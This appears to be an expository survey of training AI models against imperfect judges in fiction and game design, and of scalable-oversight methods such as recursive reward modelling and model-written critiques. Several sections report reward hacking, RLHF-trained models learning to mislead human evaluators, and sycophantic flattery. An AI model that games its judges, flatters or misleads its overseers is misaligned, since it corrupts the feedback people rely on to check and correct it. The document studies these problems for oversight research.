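The most serious limitation of both experiments is that no person graded the outputs. Opus taught the cheap judge and also measured the outcome, so if it overrates some kind of story, a policy that learns to write such stories counts as a success. Its instructions also told it that it generally dislikes clichés and explicit philosophical musings. Recovering 100 per cent of the gap means that Opus rated the policy as highly as one trained on Opus's own scores. Human readers might have seen a smaller improvement or none. The experiments also cover only two tasks, with one or two runs per method, and in both the expert was stronger than the policy. The results are evidence about training with scarce expert judgement, but they don't show what happens when that judgement is wrong.

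### Exploited rubrics and changing penalties

A policy can meet a rubric's criteria without achieving what those criteria are meant to measure, as in the lighthouse example. In Ye and Benton's later rounds, the policy's stories scored close to the maximum even under newly written rubrics, but Opus's assessments of them didn't improve.

Scores bunched near the maximum also provide a poor training signal. If real differences on the rubric have a standard deviation of one point and the judge's random error has a standard deviation of four points, only 1/(1 + 16), or about 6 per cent, of the variance in scores reflects the rubric. If the training algorithm also divides advantages by the spread of the group's scores, these mostly random differences produce updates as large as real differences would.

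Some flaws in a judge do no damage. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) found in experiments on mathematics answers that the flaw a policy exploits first is the one with the highest product of how often the policy produces answers that exploit it and how often the judge accepts those answers. By that reasoning, a developer training a model to write stories should worry most about faults that already appear occasionally in its stories.

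Overwrought prose may be one result of training against an imperfect judge. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Munich's Ludwig Maximilian University, rewrote a plain three-sentence scene in increasingly far-fetched ways and asked OpenAI's models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, to rate the versions for literary quality. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), the models consistently rated near-nonsense higher, even with their reasoning features switched on. Heilig warns that this preference could pass to later models because companies use models to judge one another's work. Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who wasn't involved, doubts that people are very different from the models in this respect. Newer models have since replaced the ones Heilig tested, and rating isolated sentences differs from judging a whole story.

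Developers can also respond to faults as they appear. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to write stories, using the reward model that Fein and colleagues had built from Reddit votes. Every five steps, a second model, GLM 5.2, read 32 recent stories with their scores. It looked for faults that the reward model seemed to favour and could add one penalty to a list. A smaller model then checked every new story against the list:

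reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply

So a story that scores 3 and has two of the listed faults ends up with 2. A penalty came off the list when none of the stories checked in a step triggered it, but it could return later, as the penalty for excessive length did.

Over 200 steps of 512 stories each, 15 different penalties appeared on the list. The researchers measured quality with a creative-writing benchmark that scores stories from 0 to 100. The policy trained on the reward model alone peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8, although its reward kept rising. The policy trained with penalties peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5. Late in training, the reward model gave the worse policy a higher average reward, 12.2 against 10.9 for the policy trained with penalties.

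GLM 5.2 was also the benchmark's judge, so part of the gain may come from using the same model's preferences in training and evaluation. Baldo and colleagues had two other models regrade the results of a second task, replying to patients in counselling, and both confirmed the advantage. They did not report such a check for the stories, and no human readers compared them. Some penalties also apply to devices that good stories use, such as a late twist that reveals a character's hidden heroism. The twist is a fault when the policy uses it constantly, but the penalty applies to each story separately, including those where the twist works well.

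Repairing the reward model, a more obvious remedy, did not prevent over-optimisation in the counselling task. Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 new pairs from the faults they had found, added them to the original 30,000 and retrained the reward model. The policy over-optimised against the new model too, mostly through different faults. The old and new reward models were 78.5 and 78.6 per cent accurate on a fixed test set, so ordinary testing would not have revealed that either was vulnerable. Penalties have a similar weakness, because GLM 5.2 can only describe a fault that has already appeared in several stories.

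### Stories that grow alike

By the end of training on the reward model alone, almost all of the stories in Baldo and colleagues' experiment contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Each story may be good on its own, so a judge that reads one story at a time cannot detect the repetition. A blind test in which readers compare one policy's story with another's would probably miss it too, unless each reader saw many stories from the same policy.

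Training tends to reduce variety even with a perfect judge. Suppose a policy is equally likely to write two kinds of ending, and the judge correctly scores one of them one point higher. With η at 0.005, each step multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 1.005. After 1,000 steps, the slightly better ending is nearly 150 times as common as the other. If only the average score counts, the best possible policy writes the same top-scoring story every time it is given the same prompt.

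This also happened when Ye and Benton trained on Opus's own scores. Beyond about 100,000 samples, the policy's outputs became much alike, and they chose by hand where to stop training. The ceiling in their experiment therefore depends partly on how much repetition they were willing to accept.

A standard protection is to subtract from the score a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, equal to some weight β times the KL divergence. The best policy then keeps every story the starting policy could write and multiplies each one's probability by a factor proportional to e^(score/β). With β at 10, a one-point advantage makes an ending only about 1.1 times as common as its rival, and a 20-point advantage makes it 7.4 times as common. The penalty also means the average score improves less. Gao and colleagues found that such a penalty worked much like stopping training early, giving no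 better true reward at any given distance from the starting policy, though they warn that the result may depend on their settings. They measured quality and not variety, so a penalty may still be worth using for fiction, although it can preserve only the variety that the starting policy had.

### When people are the judges

A reward model learns from people's judgments, so a policy that exploits the reward model's weaknesses may also learn to exploit people's. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this on questions about long passages and on programming problems. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training on people's preferences.) Both tasks have known answers, so the researchers could tell when people judged wrongly. They recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 programming students,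 who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

For the questions, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on general chatbot preferences and one on people's judgements of similar answers. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly rely on simple tests. The table gives the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct.

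| Task and training reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were barely more often correct. Readers misjudged 58.5 per cent of the answers from the model trained with the task-specific reward model. Each question had only two options, so random guessing would have produced fewer errors. Readers used the full three minutes on answers from both before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code, so the errors weren't due to a lack of effort. Wen and colleagues also trained policies directly on correctness. These policies improved at the tasks, and their mistakes misled people far less often.

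But the experiment has a serious flaw. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the policy was given only the first 482 tokens (word fragments) of passages that average about 5,000. They estimate that 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given none of the passage. Since the policy could seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model had no way to tell right answers from wrong ones, the policy could learn little except how to argue persuasively.

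Chandna and colleagues then reran the simulated part of the experiment for the general reward model. They gave both models the whole passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original it had stayed close to 50. When they kept Llama 3.1 and the reasoning but shortened the passages again, the policy learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings, but they found that roughly a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

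Wen and colleagues replied that the reward models' limits were part of the design, because human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole text either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other aids, and that the paper never mentioned the restriction. Their criticism is convincing for ordinary preference training, where a competent developer would let the judge read the passage. The human results still show what can happen when a judge cannot see the evidence. A reviewer of a safety assessment may be in that position, reading an argument about thousands of experiments without being able to check them, and there is no fuller text to give them. One proposed remedy is to give the judge critiques from another model.

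Chandna and colleagues accept the general danger and note that it has already appeared in commercial systems trained on user feedback. The best-known case came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) connects such flattery with earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, who analysed preference data from Anthropic. They found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, and that training on these preferences sometimes made models less truthful.

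It is harder to tell when a reader of fiction has been misled, because there is no answer key and enjoying a story is not a mistake. But a story can seem profound on a quick reading, and a second reading can show that its hints don't mean anything. Researchers could test for this by having readers rate the policy's stories from before and after training, once after a fast reading and again after a slow rereading. If training raised only the ratings given after the fast reading, the policy would have learned to impress hurried readers.

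## Game design: what playing can test and what it cannot

Programs can check part of a game's quality by playing it, whereas a story has to be read before anyone can judge it. Such checks are useful because models can now build whole games by themselves. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic engineer's report that Claude Fable 5.2 built the first version of a browser-based shooter from a single prompt in about eight hours, without human feedback.

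The checks have a natural order. A game has to run before anyone can finish it, and the events its designer intended have to occur before it makes sense to check whether it is balanced, rewards skill and is fun. Programs do the early checks well but are bad at measuring whether a game is fun.

### Running and finishing

A compiler translates a game's code into a form a computer can run and rejects code that breaks the rules of the programming language, but it still accepts the code for a maze with no exit. To find out whether a player could finish a puzzle, developers use a solver, a program that searches for a winning sequence of moves.

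*ScriptDoctor* (Earle, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) had language models write games in PuzzleScript, a small language for puzzles played on a grid. A solver tried sequences of moves from shortest to longest until it found a solution or had examined a million positions. The model received the compiler's error messages and the solver's results, and had ten attempts to produce a game in which every level had a solution of more than ten moves. OpenAI's o3-mini, given human-made games as examples in its prompt, wrote code that compiled in 93 per cent of trials but met the full standard in only 20 per cent. For o1 the figures were 87 and 7 per cent. The samples were small, and newer models probably do much better.

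The solver has the same limitations whichever model wrote the game. If it stops after a million positions without a solution, the level may be impossible or just too large to search within that limit. Even a solution it finds may rely on a bug. In one game by GPT-4o, where the player moves a wizard and a rogue at the same time, the solver won by using a faulty teleport that destroyed walls. Earle and colleagues found that the most complex games tended to be solvable or complex despite broken rules, or even because of them.

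They measured complexity by the number of positions the solver examined, which is a poor guide to how hard a person would find the puzzle. A crate that plays no part in the solution can stand on any free square, so adding one to a room of 50 squares could multiply the number of positions by almost 50, but a player would ignore it.

### Checking for the intended events

A game can run without containing what the designer asked for. *Mage* (Liu and Tatar, 2026) tested this with 26 small games made in the Unity game engine. In one, the player steers a blue box and wins by touching eight white ones. Four open models made 858 attempts to recreate the games. When the models worked from a plain description, 43 per cent of attempts ran without crashing, and the best model reached 80 per cent.

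Liu and Tatar then compared the steps leading to a win in each attempt's code with those in the original. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match was about 0.12 for all four models. That score comes from three of the 26 originals that have no recorded winning steps, because an attempt that also has none counts as a perfect match (3/26 is 0.12). Essentially nothing matched on the other 23 games. When the prompt contained a structured description extracted from the original game, only 14 to 21 per cent of attempts ran, but the match rose to between 0.61 and 1.00.

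Liu and Tatar conclude that plain prompts produce nearly empty scenes, which run because they contain little that could fail. But their measure exaggerates the difference between plain and structured prompts. It checks for the class names used in the original code, which the plain description left out and the structured description included, along with much of the code. A working game that called its main character "Hero" instead of "Player" could score zero. Bercovich warns of this fault in checkers built from an author's own solution. The types of component in each scene depend less on naming, and their match with the original was 0.19 to 0.43 for plain prompts and 0.24 to 0.56 for structured ones.

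Looking for the events during play avoids this problem. In *RTSGAMEBENCH*, Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns a user's request into a small scenario for Beyond All Reason, a strategy game in which players command armies in real time. They first check that the scenario launches at each of three difficulty levels. A language model then reads the request and the design document and lists about ten events that should occur, such as the first enemy wave arriving by the western ramp after about 30 seconds. An AI player plays the scenario six times, and another model looks for each event in a full log of the game.

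The list includes both victory and defeat, so a scenario that the AI player never loses, even at the hardest level, fails an item for being too easy. But an event passes if it occurs in any of the six plays, so one that a bug suppressed in four plays out of five would still pass 74 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8⁶). The same model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, also designed the scenarios, wrote the lists, controlled the player and judged the logs, so a misreading of the request could go unnoticed at every stage. Kim and colleagues reply that any such bias affects both versions of their system equally, which protects their comparison of the two versions but not the scores themselves.

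Some events are too rare in ordinary play to wait for. GameGen-Verifier, one of the systems that Luo and colleagues survey, puts a game into a chosen state and runs a short check of one rule. On 100 generated web games, its verdicts agreed with experts' labels 92.2 per cent of the time, compared with 58.8 per cent for a tester that had to explore the games. However, a check that starts in the final room doesn't show that a player can get there.

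### Balance and skill

Developers can test whether a game is balanced by having programs play both sides many times. In *Ludax*, Todd, Padula and colleagues (2025) describe a language for board-game rules that lets a computer simulate many matches at once. They score new games with measures based on GAVEL, some of the same researchers' earlier system for generating board games with evolutionary search and a language model. The programs playing the games choose each move by Monte Carlo tree search, which tries possible continuations, plays them to the end with random moves and favours the moves that led to more wins.

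An invented game shows what the measures can miss. Two players take turns placing a stone on any empty square of a seven-by-seven board. Whoever fills the last square of a row wins that row, and whoever wins more rows wins the match. In 100 matches between two copies of the same program, the first player wins 81. If the sides were equal, the first player would win about 50, with a standard deviation of 5, so luck can't explain the result and the rules favor the first player.

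The first player has an advantage because the number of safe moves is odd. A player who leaves a single gap in a row gives that row to the opponent, so each row can safely take five stones. The seven rows take 35, so the first player places the last safe stone and the second player then has to give away row after row. The designer corrects this by adding a coin toss before each match. If it lands heads, one square is blocked, which leaves 34 safe stones and gives the second player the advantage. The first player now wins 52 matches out of 100.

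| Measure | How it is calculated | Original rules | With the coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Share of matches that reach an end | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Decisiveness | Share of matches that aren't draws | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Agency | Share of turns with more than one legal move | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Coverage | Share of squares used | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Balance | 1 minus the gap between the players' win rates | 0.38 | 0.96 |
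| Strategic depth | Win rate of a program that searches more, minus that of one that searches less | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Overall score | Harmonic mean of the six | 0.66 | 0.79 |

The corrected game is fair on average but still dull. Once both players know the trick, the coin toss decides the match before anyone moves. The agency score is almost perfect, even though nearly every choice is between squares that make no difference. Strategic depth is 0.40 only because programs that search a little further blunder less often.

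The harmonic mean divides the number of measures by the sum of their reciprocals, so a zero on any measure makes the whole score zero. Low scores above zero reduce it much less. Todd and colleagues call a game potentially interesting if it scores above 0.4. With the other measures unchanged, the original rules would pass that test until the first player won 95 matches out of 100. A developer who looked only at the overall score would miss a serious flaw that the balance measure shows.

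In a trial by Todd and colleagues, 95 of 100 games written by the open model GPT-OSS-120B ran, and 83 scored above 0.4. For a smaller Llama 4 model, 82 ran and 42 scored above 0.4. When a program combined rules at random, 4 games ran and none scored above 0.4. The median score was 0.59 for GPT-OSS's games that ran and 0.69 for ten existing games, including Hex and draughts. Todd and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. The programs that played the games searched only 100 continuations per move, and no people rated the games.

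All ten existing games passed, including noughts and crosses. Perfect players always draw at that game, so its decisiveness, and therefore its whole score, would be zero. It passed because the programs playing it make mistakes. Perfect testers would also reject draughts, which is a draw with perfect play, and Connect Four, which the first player can always win, though both are popular. Weak testers can accept a bad game because they miss a trick that people would find within an evening. The most informative tester plays about as well as the people the game is for.

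### Predicting fairness and fun from the rules

Designers would save even more time if a model could judge a game from its rules. Collins and colleagues compared models' predictions with people's for 121 two-player grid games, most of them new variants of noughts and crosses. More than 450 people judged the games without playing them first, with about 20 answering each question about each game. The models received nearly the same instructions and answered 20 times per game.

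To assess fairness, participants estimated how likely a draw was and how likely the first player was to win if there was no draw. The researchers combined the two answers into an expected payoff, the first player's chance of winning minus their chance of losing. If a participant estimates an 80 per cent chance of a draw and a 60 per cent chance that the first player wins otherwise, the expected payoff is 0.12 − 0.08 = 0.04, which is almost fair.

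For the 78 games with an estimate of optimal play, the researchers measured how closely other estimates matched it using R², the share of the variation in one set of numbers that another set accounts for. GPT-5's estimates had an R² of 0.82, o3's 0.71 and people's 0.62. Three older models that answered without reasoning scored between 0.19 and 0.35, worse than the 0.39 from simulating players who move at random.

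GPT-5's estimates were closer than o3's to the game-theoretic payoffs but further from people's judgements. On a three-by-three board where the first player starts with two pieces, GPT-5 correctly estimated a payoff of 1, a certain win for the first player, while people's average estimate was 0.54. On a five-by-five board where three in a row wins but the first player can use only diagonals, people thought the game was nearly even, at 0.12. GPT-5's estimate went from −0.63 at its lowest reasoning setting to 1.00 at its highest. Whether game theory or people's judgement is the better reference depends on the purpose. A tournament organiser needs to know the result under optimal play, because competitors will eventually find a forced win, while the designer of a family game may care more about what beginners notice.

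People and models scored how fun each game was from 0 to 100, and could define fun as they liked. The scores from models that answered without reasoning matched people's poorly. Reasoning improved the match, but more capable models were not consistently closer to people's scores, although they had been closer to optimal play. Where the researchers could read a model's reasoning, it almost always covered challenge and strategic richness. The models differed on other factors, such as balance, which Llama 3.1 mentioned in 48 per cent of its answers and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 86 per cent.

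Models generally reasoned much less about fun than about fairness, and they judged fun mostly by comparing the game with familiar ones. DeepSeek R1 gave a four-in-a-row game on a four-by-nine board 38 points and cited "simulations" in which the first player won about 75 per cent of the time, but it had run no simulations in its reasoning. People also disagreed among themselves, and their scores for one game formed two clusters, which most of the models missed.

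All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the games are all of one narrow type. The more basic limit is that the people rated how much fun they expected to have. Their ratings can help a designer choose which ideas to build, but they can't show whether players enjoyed the result.

### When people play

Studies of actual play show why enjoyment is hard to infer from other measurements. Luo and colleagues describe one in which 24 people solved virtual-reality puzzles with different amounts of AI help. Workload was lowest when the AI played by itself, but this also reduced enjoyment, immersion and the sense of challenge, so a tester that measured only workload would have recommended a version that people enjoyed less.

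In another study, 102 people played a tile-matching game released on Google Play. They finished 55 per cent of the levels they started when GPT-4 chose the settings, and 35 per cent when the settings were random. But the two groups already differed on the first level, before GPT-4 had any information about the player. Its levels may simply have been easier, and player retention would have been at least as hard to interpret.

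Kim and colleagues had four experienced players try both games in each of 20 pairs and say which was better. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.62 on how well the games fitted the request, 0.59 on how complete they were and 0.51 on fun and balance, which programs are also worst at assessing. With only 20 pairs, though, these differences could be due to chance. Because one question covered both fun and balance, it is also unclear whether the players disagreed about taste or about which side had the advantage.

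### Simulated players as substitutes

Simulated players are useful for finding faults, but several results show that it is risky to treat them as a sample of the public. In the same project, the evaluated player and two allies faced four opponents controlled by the game's own programs. At the easiest setting, people won every match and the best AI player won 17 per cent. In a contest between four separate players, people again won every match and the best AI player won 20 per cent. A designer who relied on the AI player's results would have made both contests far too easy for people.

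Two AI players also attempted the hardest versions of five generated scenarios and won none of 50 attempts. This is weak evidence that those versions are unwinnable rather than just difficult, because on the hardest versions of scenarios that people had designed, human players won 60 to 70 per cent of the time and no AI player won more than 40 per cent.

Making the AI player stronger would not solve this, because a designer also needs to know how beginners will do. Collins and colleagues found that instructions could bring o3 closer to optimal play, but that it was harder to make GPT-5 imitate a novice. A simple program that looks only a short way ahead, as beginners do, may be a better stand-in for them. Its fairness estimates had an R² of 0.69 with optimal play, close to the 0.62 for people's estimates, while a tree-search program's reached 0.89.

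Players also differ in what they want. Some developers give simulated players different goals, such as exploring or fighting, so that they visit different parts of a game. Luo and colleagues point out that this variety helps find faults but may not match the mix of behaviour among real players, which researchers can check only against records of people playing. Even an accurate imitation of people's moves would leave out their reactions. A program will place 35 meaningless stones just as it would play a tense endgame, whereas a person might stop after ten.

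### Playtest scores as a training target

Automated playtests take little enough compute to score every game in a training run, but a policy trained on them may learn tricks like the coin toss. It could raise a game's agency score by adding a pointless alternative to every forced move, or its strategic depth score by making players do long sums. Something similar happened without any training in Earle and colleagues' experiment. When told to make puzzles harder, the model often just stretched the level by a few rows or scattered obstacles around it. Over-optimising against a playtest would make such shortcuts more common.

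Luck also affects the balance score. In 100 matches of a perfectly fair game, the gap between the players' win rates averages about 8 percentage points, which gives a score of 0.92. Rewarding a game with 0.97 over one with 0.92 would therefore mostly reward luck. A pass mark works better, such as requiring the first player to win between 40 and 60 of the matches. A fair game without draws then passes about 96 per cent of the time, and the policy gains nothing by improving the game's balance further.

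Developers can also keep some tests out of training. Luo and colleagues suggest checking whether an improvement holds up in new play scenarios, separate checks in the game engine and human review. They describe a system called Play2Code, in which an AI playtester tells a coding agent what went wrong so that the agent can fix it. The playtester never sees the criteria for the final score, so it can't pass them on to the coding agent.

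### Saving people's time for the last question

The best judge differs from layer to layer. SWE-Game, another project in the survey by Luo and colleagues, compared ways of checking whether agent-built games behaved correctly. With working and faulty behaviours weighted equally, programs that tested the behaviour directly were right 92.6 per cent of the time, compared with 78.4 per cent for a model watching video. A model with a rubric judged visual quality well, and its scores had a correlation of 0.83 with human ratings of 200 clips.

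A sensible procedure therefore runs the quick, reliable tests first and gives people only the games that pass. If the tests removed 95 per cent of the games, the earlier estimate of 400,000 hours of human play for a training run would fall to 20,000. The saving shrinks during training because more games pass as the policy learns to meet the tests, and people then have to judge a sample of them.

Tests also reject good games. Earle and colleagues note that many interesting human-made puzzles have short solutions, so their ten-move minimum would exclude some of them. A test for balance between opposing sides could reject a good cooperative game, which has no opposing sides. People should therefore also play a random sample of the rejected games, and developers should drop any test that often rejects games people like.

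Similarly, in a safety assessment, a program can rerun the experiments and recompute the statistics, but a reviewer still has to judge whether those experiments would have exposed a hidden objective.

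## Helping the judge with critiques, decomposition and recursive reward modelling

People still have to judge what programs can't check, which may be a long novel or a report on thousands of experiments. Other models can help by summarising the output, listing its faults or answering questions about it. This only makes sense if people can judge the help more reliably than they can judge the original output.

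### Recursive reward modelling

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, built a training procedure on this idea and named it recursive reward modelling:

1. Choose a task whose outputs people can judge unaided, such as spotting contradictions in a short text. Train a reward model on their judgements, then train a helper against that reward model.
2. Choose a harder task. People judge its outputs with the helper's assistance, and a new reward model learns from these assisted judgements.
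3. Train a stronger model on the harder task against the new reward model.
4. Use the models trained so far to help people judge a still harder task, and repeat.

A helper might summarise large amounts of data, supply background information, solve a smaller problem that the person has set aside, or interpret the internal workings of the model being trained. Leike and colleagues describe the rounds as a sequence for clarity, but suggest that training all the models together may work better. The helpers would then practise on the kind of output they will have to assess.

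The procedure assumes that judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues accept that this is false for some tasks, such as answering a yes-or-no question, because a bare "yes" is as hard to check as the question is to answer. They argue that it holds if the person also asks for an explanation. Each helper's task must also be simpler and narrower than the task it helps people judge.

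They compare the procedure with a logical formula:

∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

This means "there is an x such that, for every y, φ is true". With one helper, x could be a novel, y an objection to it, and φ the person's verdict that the novel survives the objection. Each further round adds another quantifier (a "there is" or a "for every"). Most statements that mathematicians care about need only a finite number of quantifiers, so Leike and colleagues suggest that the method could cover a very wide range of tasks. But the comparison holds only if the helper finds a serious objection whenever one exists and the person judges it correctly.

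### Three helpers for a fantasy novel

Leike and colleagues illustrate the method with a model that writes fantasy novels. The judge's helpers summarise the plot, check spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel because it covers one aspect and requires writing much less text. Leike and colleagues think most educated people could do them.

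Suppose the novels are 120,000 words long and the developers train three helpers. The plot helper lists contradictions and quotes both passages, such as a chapter where iron burns elves and a later one where an elf wears an iron crown. The prose helper marks repeated phrases and clumsy paragraphs. The character helper traces each important decision back to the scenes that prepare for it. People train the helpers on short texts, which they can read in full to see what a helper missed.

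A reader then scores each novel using the three reports, looking up the passages they quote. At 200 words a minute, reading the whole novel would take ten hours. If the reports cut this to one hour, scoring 1,000 novels would take 1,000 hours instead of 10,000. A reward model learns to predict the assisted scores, and the novel-writing model trains against it.

The first step is much more reliable for plot than for prose. Anyone can look up two quoted passages and see whether they conflict, but in the comparison with MFA-trained readers, general readers barely agreed on which of two passages was better written. In *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, the first model in the chain learns from human feedback alone, so no earlier model can correct a taste or a mistake that the first judges share.

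Leike and colleagues add that the helpers must cover every aspect that matters, because training may push a neglected aspect in any direction. The three helpers above ignore pacing. A novel could have polished sentences, believable characters and no contradictions, and still spend 300 pages on an uneventful journey. A reader who relied mainly on the reports might miss this. Leike and colleagues suggest having one model propose a list of aspects and another look for omissions.

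Their other example is a model that runs experiments and writes a research paper, with a helper that checks whether the experiments were sound and whether the paper reports them accurately. They point out that peer reviewers routinely assess work that took far more skill and effort to produce than to review. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that the method would work for a safety assessment, because the separate pieces of evidence may contain the same mistakes.

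### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a related method, iterated amplification, in which the helper answers questions instead of assessing outputs. A person who faces a hard question asks the current model several easier ones and combines its replies into an answer. The model then learns to give that answer directly, which makes it a better helper for harder questions. At first the model's replies are random, so it learns only from questions the person can answer without help. Leike and colleagues regard recursive reward modelling as a version of this method that trains on rewards instead of imitating answers.

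Christiano and colleagues tested it on five algorithmic problems. In one, the model is given a fixed shuffle of 64 items and must find where an item ends up after up to 63 repetitions. To find its position after 12 shuffles, the model can first find where it is after six, then where an item in that position goes after six more. Each question breaks down into questions about roughly half as many shuffles, so a model that can handle small numbers of shuffles can learn to handle larger ones.

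Models trained with iterated amplification learned all five problems almost as quickly as models trained on correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. Iterated amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 expert demonstrations of how to split up a question and combine the replies, while ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers. But the demonstrations came from a program written for each problem, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge.

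Their more realistic example is choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. A person could ask separately about usefulness, cost and risk, then split usefulness into capacity, reliability and which groups each design serves. To combine the answers, the person has to make value judgements, such as how much risk to accept, and the model is supposed to learn these judgements from how the person does it.

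Splitting up a question in this way can be very inefficient. Christiano and colleagues reply that it only has to help a little, because a model can still learn from a team of its copies that does 10 per cent better than a single copy. The model may then learn to answer the whole question in one step. A poor split does more harm in recursive reward modelling, because the policy trains against the resulting score and can exploit whatever the helpers leave out.

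### Summarising books in pieces

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) tried decomposition on books, mostly novels averaging over 100,000 words. The model, GPT-3, could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, so a program cut each book into about 200 pieces. The model summarised each piece, with its summaries of earlier pieces as context. It then summarised these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated the process until it had one summary of the whole book.

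People wrote example summaries and chose the better of two model-written summaries, and the researchers trained a reward model on those choices. The judges compared each summary only with the text it summarised, which at higher levels consisted of other summaries, so they never had to read the book. Reading and summarising a whole book took a person more than 13 hours, over 50 times as long as one of these smaller tasks.

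For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020, which the model had not seen in training. Each reader wrote a summary and rated the other summaries, both human and model-written, from 1 to 7. Just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6, and just over 15 per cent scored 5. Some human summaries received the same scores, but the model's average was well below the human average.

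Some of the losses came from reading books in pieces. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for the heroine's "hand" for a dance, and the model, which saw only part of the chapter, reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues expect similar trouble with mysteries, where a detail may become important only at the end. The model can also miss a slow build-up of love or resentment, because each sign of it is too small to include in a chapter summary. Readers complained that the model confused characters and missed the essence of stories, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir never mentioned his presidency. Summaries of non-fiction did better, with all six non-fiction books among the 11 that scored highest.

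Errors also built up between levels. Summaries of whole books scored clearly lower than those at any single step, and training on the upper levels brought no overall improvement. When the input summaries were less coherent, judges agreed less about which combined summary was better, which made the training signal worse. Wu and colleagues think letting judges consult the original text might have helped.

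Today's models can read a whole novel at once, so they don't need to split it up this way. But a human judge who reads only a summary still can't tell what it has left out.

### Models that point out flaws

A critique directs the judge to possible problems in an output without splitting the output into parts. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticise summaries that answered a question about a text. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the kingdom is in a video game.

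People looked for flaws in summaries, either alone or with eight critiques from the model. With the critiques, they found about 50 per cent more flaws. But they might have accepted false criticisms from the model, so the researchers also had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw. The writers then checked which criticisms of their summaries were valid.

| Misleading summaries | Without help | With critiques |
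|---|---|---|
| Judges found the deliberate flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The help therefore led judges to make more valid criticisms without noticeably increasing the share of false ones. But most of the additional flaws they found across all the summaries were minor, and the task was not very hard for people even without help.

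Saunders and colleagues also asked whether a model could detect flaws that it didn't put into words. They had it write two summaries and chose between them in two ways. One used the model's own estimate of the probability that a summary had a flaw. The other used the most serious flaw stated in its critiques, with a person checking whether the criticism was valid. Choosing by the model's estimate gave better summaries, and this advantage didn't shrink in larger models. The reverse was true for addition and reading-comprehension questions.

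This may mean that the model knew about problems it failed to state, which would be worrying for oversight because a judge can't act on an unstated problem. But Saunders and colleagues mention that the model may instead have recognised the style of writers who tended to make mistakes, without knowing what was wrong with a particular summary.

### Training a critic on planted bugs

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4 to review code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train the critic. Because the contractors knew about the bug, they could tell a critique that found it from one that merely sounded thorough. Critics trained without planted bugs did much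 worse, probably because contractors agreed less often about which critique was better.

The human reviewers typically had five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. The critic caught many more planted bugs than they did. On code with ChatGPT's own errors, contractors preferred the critic's reviews to human ones 63 per cent of the time.

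But the critic also invented bugs and complained about trivial matters far more often than people did. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this by generating several critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also include more false ones. People who edited the critic's review did better on this trade-off. Their reviews were much more thorough than those of people working alone, and contained fewer invented or trivial bugs than the critic's own reviews, though still more than purely human reviews.

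The critic also found problems outside programming. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated "flawless", most of which contained no code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique and substantially lowered its rating in 24 per cent of cases. Without critiques, second raters did so for 6 per cent of "flawless" answers. The comparison exaggerates the critic's effect if the 24 per cent covers only answers the critic had flagged, since those were more likely to have faults.

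Critics that help people find more flaws do not necessarily help them reach better verdicts. Leike describes a test in which people had to tell working programs from faulty ones without running them. Their average accuracy was higher with a critic, but the difference could have been due to chance. A critic can also lead people to reject working programs by finding fault with them. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether training on critic-assisted judgements produces a better policy, and they describe their work as only the first step of recursive reward modelling.

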